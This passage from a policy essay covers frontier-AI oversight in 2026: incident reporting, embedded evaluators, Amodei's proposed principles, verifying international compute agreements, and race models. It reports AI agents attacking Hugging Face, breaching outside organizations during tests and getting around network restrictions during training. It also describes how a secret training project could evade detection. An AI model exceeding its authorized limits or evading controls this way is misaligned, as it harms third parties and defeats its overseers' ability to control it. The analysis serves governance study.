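- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Officials could limit the use of AI to design AI.

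The state could also order an emergency shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift it once the danger was gone.

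None of these recommendations is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, consider the states the best hope for quick action, since some people expect full recursive self-improvement as early as next summer.

None of the laws in the table specifically requires developers to disclose how much computing power they use for automated research. This is an important gap, because that figure could show that a company was handing more of its research to AI well before it released a better model.

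### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that teams from organizations such as METR should report incidents, check whether companies follow their safety commitments, and examine both the finished models and how companies train them. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Two months later, Anthropic said it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

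Amodei compares these AI evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, the evaluators work for private organizations and need the company's permission to enter. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

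Evaluators have also received less access than promised. Zvi thinks it is useful that Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in, but finds that neither company shows them everything an employee could see. One reason is that the companies have valuable methods to protect, and they restrict some of this information even among their own staff. The public sees even less. For example, Anthropic removed key evidence from METR's report.

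California's report suggests one way around this problem. Licensed auditors would send their findings to the state without redactions, so officials could check the evidence without showing it to competitors. The state would need enough technical staff to understand the evidence and would have to keep it secure.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei argued in June that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines what he thinks a federal law should contain. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes the five principles:

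1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess risks before they start training or internally using a new frontier model, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or auditors it licenses, would test models. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit independent evaluators with access close to that of an employee.
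4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
5. **Standards that rise with capability.** Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safety and security.

States could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the federal law.

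The first two principles would close the gap for internal deployment. The fourth would slow development directly, by an amount that depends on how often developers finish new models. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. A 14-day wait before using the new model would remove about 12% of the time in which it could help, a 60-day wait would remove half, and a 90-day wait three-quarters. Research would slow by less than this because the developer could keep using the previous model. A company might also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much more capable model.

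Anthropic is testing the 14-day version on itself. During the wait, it can use the new model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. For its most sensitive models, it now requires computing clusters that few people can access.

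Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Would the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

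Many critics suspect Anthropic's motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the auditors Anthropic proposes would come from a network of organizations with financial and personal ties to the company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large developers can afford lawyers to deal with complicated rules and will use those rules to keep rivals out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

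Some people who worry about AI share this suspicion. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping superintelligence, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation, as did people who think fears of AI are exaggerated. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who also signed, says that several safety groups privately agreed but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. Outsiders cannot check his claim, but it is consistent with what Saurous said about soft pressure.

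The complaint that the rules would burden small companies is less convincing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the thresholds Anthropic proposed in June, which would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with 20 employees would be exempt. The rules could hurt a well-funded newcomer just above the thresholds, which would have to build a compliance department while trying to catch up. A waiting period could also help whichever developer is ahead when it begins, because it would limit rivals' use of AI to close the gap.

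Anthropic's own delay has a drawback, however, because Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October while Anthropic has waited. The critics' strongest argument is about the choice of auditors. A company that selects and pays its own auditor can replace one that asks awkward questions. Whatever Anthropic's motives are, this problem would be much smaller if the state assigned auditors and paid them from a general fee.

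### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Several AI systems interfered with outside computers in 2026, often during tests that their developers had set up badly. The authorities should be able to learn of such events through any reporting system in time to act on them. This timeline lists the main incidents and what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breach outside organizations during cybersecurity tests |
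| 18 June | An AI incident affects Australia's Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses breaches of three organizations |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
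| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it has halted some tests and training |
| 10 September | The Australian government first hears about the June incident |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets around network restrictions during training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI reports this and announces a wider pause |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack |

Hugging Face noticed the July attack first. It disclosed the attack publicly four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and a week had passed since the attack ended. OpenAI was running the agents, so it should have been in the best position to notice what they were doing. If Hugging Face had been less alert, or had kept quiet to protect its reputation, the public might have learned about the attack much later.

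Legal deadlines would not have prevented this delay because they normally start when the developer discovers an incident. Counting from 20 July, California's 15-day limit would have ended on 4 August, New York's 72-hour limit, had its law been in force, on 23 July, and California's proposed 48-hour limit on 22 July. A shorter deadline gets the report to officials sooner, but it would not have shortened the week in which OpenAI did not know about the incident. It could even make a company slower to investigate, since the company would have nothing to report until it discovered an incident.

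It is also unclear whether SB 53 required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal, so the first three kinds of incident do not apply. The fourth might apply because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived the company, whether the test was designed to provoke such behavior, and whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public also cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

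European rules may have gone further. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, are expected to file a first report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the code applied depends partly on whether OpenAI had put the models on the European market or intended to.

California took a different route by suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He called the attack a predictable result of OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated tests. The court has not yet decided the case. The suit may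 discourage future carelessness, but it came four months after the attack, too late to provide early warning.

Notification was slower in the Australian case. The government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened, more than five times California's 15-day limit, though that limit would have run from discovery. SB 53 would not have helped Australia directly, because its incident reports go to California's emergency office, not to foreign governments or other victims. A government that learns of an intrusion after 12 weeks has lost much of its chance to preserve evidence, warn users and look for further damage. A duty to tell the affected organization promptly would therefore be useful even for incidents too small to count as possible catastrophes.

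Anthropic's breaches were also slow to become public. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests went back to April, so at least three months passed before the company disclosed the earliest ones. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. Google has had a test breach as well. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This is sensible because these companies use similar tests and might make similar mistakes.

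OpenAI reported the September incident much faster, within five days. Its monitoring may have improved, but an agent inside a company's own training run is also easier to trace than an attack on someone else's network.

### What the companies paused

The incidents led to interruptions, most of them short. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

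OpenAI's second pause was broader. Press Trust of India reported that it covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models, and that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the leading models.

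These pauses show that companies can stop some work when they are worried enough, even with competitors close behind, but not that they fixed the problems before resuming. Each company chose what to stop, for how long, and what would count as sufficient improvement. Anthropic says it will extend its current delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January, but Anthropic itself will decide whether they are. An embedded evaluator could confirm that training had stopped and report whether the promised safeguards were working, if the company let the evaluator check both and publish the findings.

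## Could a secret project be found, and an international agreement checked?

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed pausing only if rivals in other countries, including China, verifiably pause too. That would require a way to check another country's data centers and find any it hasn't declared. Outsiders could probably find a secret project as large as today's biggest training runs. They might miss one a tenth of that size, and better algorithms keep reducing the size a dangerous project needs.

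### What a large project leaves behind

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, needs about 140 megawatts, as calculated earlier, which is enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Some newer sites are much larger. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as Seattle and will take a few thousand construction workers about two years to build.

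| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Construction, cooling equipment, heat | Small sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Chip sales records | Who bought the chips | Where the chips are now, and who rents them |
| Energy data | Large, constant demand | Private power plants, and whether the user is a data center |
| Whistleblowers | A project's purpose and any deception | Projects with few, loyal staff |
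| Intelligence services | Private plans and communications | Projects that keep good secrets |

Cooling equipment makes large data centers easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that 10,000 H100s produce about 10 megawatts of heat but fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on such a small building stands out. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

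Koopmanschap and Barten cite the work of Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. This is useful evidence about ordinary data centers, but a government trying to hide one could disguise the cooling or build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They don't estimate the probability of finding a deliberately hidden site or how long it would take.

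The time a secret project takes matters as much as the annual chance of detecting it. Suppose investigators have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret site. If construction takes two years and training three months, they have a 55% chance of finding it before training ends. If the builders instead convert an existing warehouse in six months, the chance falls to 23%.

Sales records account for many more chips than satellites have located. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the sites of only about 15%. They think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, though the missing chips probably have many different owners.

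Energy data is less distinctive, because smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also use a lot of power day and night. A government could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for a large cluster.

Investigators can't rely on official documents alone either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of data centers in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what their builders announced, and finds inconsistencies. But images need interpretation. Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly by counting its cooling fans, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the true cooling capacity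 can be twice or half the estimate. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a working bitcoin mine in Texas, taken at a resolution of 3.5 meters.

People may be the best source on what a building is for. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63% if 1,000 people know and 5% if 50 do. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up ways to gather information from people, including interviews and whistleblower protection, in less than a year.

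### How inspectors could check what chips have computed

Inspectors who have found a data center still need to know whether its chips are training a forbidden model. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model:

1. Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
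3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the developer to show which training run produced each snapshot.
4. They rerun short parts of that training and check that the results match.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a country has a million chips and uses 1% of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method works only if the chips' owner can't alter the snapshots and nobody has a secret stock of chips that inspectors can't sample. Shavit therefore also proposed tracking chips from the factory.

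*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that an agreement need not depend on any one technology. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. If each layer missed half of all violations and the failures were independent, the six together would miss fewer than 2%. In practice, a determined government might defeat several layers at once, for example by intimidating everyone who could talk. Inspectors would also look for hidden rooms and implausible explanations, such as a major AI company claiming that it used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations.

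The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and monitor training above 10²². Countries would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, and the rules would apply to clusters as small as 16 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier for H100-class chips, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but take about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret group with slightly fewer chips could not quickly reach the banned level.

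Sixteen H100s use about as much power as ten electric kettles, so satellites wouldn't detect them. MIRI's plan would depend on tracking chips from the factory and on people reporting violations. It would also mean giving up some useful AI and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors.

Power meters offer a simpler check at a declared site. During ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a fast meter can often distinguish this pattern from that of chips answering users' questions, and that the best ways of hiding it make training slower or less effective. Total energy use is a weaker check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much undeclared work could fit within the uncertainty about how much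 energy the declared work should have used. At a 100-megawatt site, an uncertainty of 5% would leave room for roughly 3,500 chips.

Countries could use satellites, inspectors, cameras, power meters and interviews as soon as they agreed to. Secure snapshots and other checks inside the chips need new hardware or firmware, and devices that monitor network traffic without revealing trade secrets need more development. Engineers are also working on ways to modify data centers so they can run models but not train them, though *Plan A* acknowledges that much work remains. If these methods left doubts, inspectors could cut a site's power and confirm that it stayed off. This is reliable but expensive, because it stops permitted work too.

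### Smuggled chips, scattered sites and smaller runs

Chip smuggling is easiest to prevent at the source. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only three companies make the specialized memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Chips already sold are harder to track, since their owners may have moved them or may falsely report them as broken.

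Finding a data center may not reveal who is using its chips, because they can be rented. A company in one country can rent 10,000 chips in another, where satellites and sales records will show only an ordinary data center with a legitimate owner. The owner would have to identify its customers and notice when several small customers are really one large one. The US Commerce Department has recently restricted access to advanced chips through overseas data centers, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports, because Chinese organizations could otherwise rent hardware they are not allowed to buy.

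A developer could also divide a training run among many sites. This used to be impractical because the chips must constantly exchange data, but *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a DeepMind method that makes such training use about 100 times less network bandwidth. If a developer split 10,000 chips evenly among ten sites, each site would use about a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between 1,300 and 30,000 data centers at least that large. But dividing the chips among sites doesn't hide who bought them, and it requires more buildings, suppliers and people who might reveal the project.

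The hardest case is a project that needs few chips to begin with. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, as discussed earlier, a run that needs 100,000 chips now would need 1,200 in four years. Satellites can probably find 100,000 chips but would have little chance of finding 1,200. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding hidden chips will be the first enforcement task to become unworkable. An agreement signed soon would be easier to check than one signed in five years, because inspectors could count the chips while a dangerous project still needs many of them.

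Supporters of Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, are more optimistic. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. They also report that a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But even 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, and if the open projects have paused, a slow secret project could eventually overtake them. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the plan's model of secret projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty.

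### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but it had a secret nuclear weapons program throughout the 1980s. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha to check the material Iraq had declared, while other buildings there housed part of the secret program. Iraq also enriched uranium by a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned, and foreign intelligence services largely overlooked this work. The full program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

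The Additional Protocol of 1997 then gave the agency broader powers in countries that accept it. Inspectors can visit undeclared sites and test dust and soil for the tiny particles of uranium that enrichment leaves behind. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centers would have the same weakness as the old nuclear inspections.

Nuclear inspectors have some advantages over AI inspectors. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls each year. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect, but training a forbidden model doesn't. Nuclear material also can't be copied, whereas a thief could copy a trained model's weights and carry them out of the country on a few disks. But AI inspectors would have far better satellite images than anyone had in 1990, and there are fewer factories making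 the chips than mines producing uranium.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it and then expanded its biological weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia did not admit it until 1992. Whistleblowers were also slow to emerge, and the first senior scientist to defect left in 1989, 14 years after the ban took effect.

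This case is a reason to doubt that a large workforce would quickly expose a secret project, especially in a dictatorship. It is a poor comparison for today's largest training runs, because an anthrax laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory and does not need a power station. The comparison will improve as dangerous training needs fewer chips.

### Would rivals keep to an agreement?

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter that prompted IFP's recommendations, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Willison (2026) lists Pachocki, Amodei, Clark and Ilya Sutskever among its signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open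 Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. The signatories know what AI development involves, but many would have to accept a slowdown only if their competitors did too, so they gave up little by signing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which also applies to countries. Suppose two countries would each score 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If one secretly raced while the other slowed down, the cheater would score 4 and the other 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

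Verification can change this. Suppose that discovering a cheater ends the agreement and both countries return to racing. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating scores 4 − 2*p* on average, which is worse than the 3 for complying only when *p* is above 50%. If the other country also punishes the cheater so severely that it scores 0, the average falls to 4 − 4*p*, and *p* only has to be above 25%. Severe punishment can therefore make up for weak detection, provided that the cheater is discovered before it finishes.

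In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, described a system of such punishments. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, countries watch one another's AI projects, and if one makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage its project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centers. The three think the leading powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. MAIM needs no treaty, so it could work even between countries that refuse inspections.

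Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country might not recognize a rival's decisive advance in AI until it was too late, or might attack in response to one that never happened. Even METR, with Anthropic's help, could not determine exactly how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information. Sabotage might also fail, since a country can keep copies of its models and spread its chips across different sites. Bombing a data center could start a war between nuclear powers.

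Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage only needs to delay a project, and that fear of it may be enough to make governments negotiate. But the threat could not deter reliably unless countries first agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance. MAIM therefore seems more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement with clear limits than as a substitute for one.

### Talks between the United States and China

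*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in September 2026, even though Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

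Governments can share over a hotline only what they know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. A hotline would have been little use during the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet realized that its agents were responsible.

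Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because an outside observer could hardly tell an officer who considers the software's recommendations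 from one who approves them all automatically.

On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what they would be or when they would be negotiated. So far, the two countries have announced no limit on training and no right to inspect each other's data centers. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the present relationship allows, partly because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

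## Could monitoring itself increase the danger?

Monitoring could make AGI more dangerous if it showed rival developers how close they were to one another. In one model of an AI race, teams that know each other's capabilities often take fewer precautions. Monitoring can also give governments too much power, expose secrets, make people feel safer than they are, or lead competitors into illegal agreements. Most of these risks depend on who receives which information, so the people who design the monitoring can reduce them.

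### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

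A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 2, one team can be up to 2 points ahead in capability, while abandoning safety completely gains a team only 1 point.

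Armstrong and his co-authors calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, they choose these levels of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

- If the teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, each chooses µ ÷ 2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability ÷ (1 + *e*).
- If everyone's capability is public, the stronger team chooses the gap between the two ÷ *e*.

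Suppose enmity is 1, µ is 2, and the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the gap is 0.3, so the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

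The stronger team cuts its safety so much because its rival is watching. If it chose a safety level of 0.4, the rival could win by cutting its own to just under 0.1. The rival would then have almost a 10% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. If the stronger team chooses 0.3, the rival can only tie, and only by abandoning safety completely, so it has nothing to gain by trying.

Public information can also make a race safer. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the stronger team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, because it fears its rival may be stronger. If it can also see how weak its rival is, it chooses 0.6.

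The next table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

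More enmity always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Extra teams can then reduce the risk because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Publishing everyone's capability raises the risk in most of these examples but lowers it in the fourth, where enmity and µ are both low.

In GCRI's 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues summarize the model but leave out the effect of information, which bears directly on their own work. They recorded each project's size partly to see how similar the projects' capabilities might be, and they published the results where every project's developers could read them. This probably did little harm, since size turned out to be a poor guide to capability.

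### Does the result apply to AGI developers?

The safest column of the table, in which developers don't know their own capabilities, is no longer an option. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now measure their own progress constantly, so the practical question is whether their rivals should learn about it too.

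The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, regardless of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this assumption with a parameter for how decisive a small lead is. A country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. In their main simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above it. Even above 6, the difference can be small. With the same settings but no luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private.

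The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. Openness had the opposite effect with Sputnik, when the Soviet Union's public demonstration of a satellite spurred on the United States, a close rival that had given its own program low priority. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't test it.

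The race to build AGI may now have the features that make publicity dangerous. The leading models have very similar test scores, and the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If AI can speed up its own development, a small lead could be decisive. Developers act on their beliefs about this as well as on the facts, so a monitor that exaggerates progress could make the race worse by convincing everyone that AGI is near.

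However, rivals can already test each other's released models. Monitoring would mainly add information about unreleased models and internal research, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A competitor could respond to that estimate by cutting safety work, but there is no public evidence that any has done so.

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But a developer's carelessness can matter long before anyone wins, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the rivals know, and strengthens the case for outside supervision of all the leading developers.

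### Who should learn what?

In these models, information about a team's capability increases the danger only when rivals learn it. If a regulator learns each team's capability in confidence, the teams know no more about each other than before. If the regulator can also enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, the risk cannot exceed 10%, whatever the teams know about each other.

Monitoring teams' safety precautions, however, could reduce the danger. Suppose two teams have equal capabilities, both know it, and enmity is 1. In the 2013 model, both abandon safety, disaster is certain, and each gets a payoff of 0. If both took complete precautions, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. Both would benefit from an agreement to take precautions, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it. The model doesn't include such agreements, so it leaves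 out one of the main benefits of monitoring.

Rivals may sometimes need to know about each other's capabilities as well. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the capability gap between the two countries is the right size, so both need a reliable estimate of it.

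Some facts fall into both categories. A regulator can use the share of a company's research that AI does to judge how closely people supervise the work, but competitors can use it to judge how fast the company may be moving. The "fire alarm" that Levin and Maas hoped for has a similar problem, since it could set off a crash program even in a country whose government wasn't sure AGI was within reach.

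### Open development

Open development goes much further than monitoring, because anyone can use what a project publishes. Goertzel favors it as a way to keep large corporations from controlling AGI. Bostrom accepts that it would make a monopoly less likely, but in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) he worries more about its effect on the race to build AGI. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and more of them stay close to the front. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. It can do that work and keep its lead if its nearest rival is a year behind, but not if five rivals are a month behind.

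Supporters of openness can reply that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom answers that systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and that even very different ones might not act in people's interests. He finds two other arguments for openness more persuasive. Outside experts may notice dangers that a project's own staff have rationalized away. And if competitors expect to share the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to rush.

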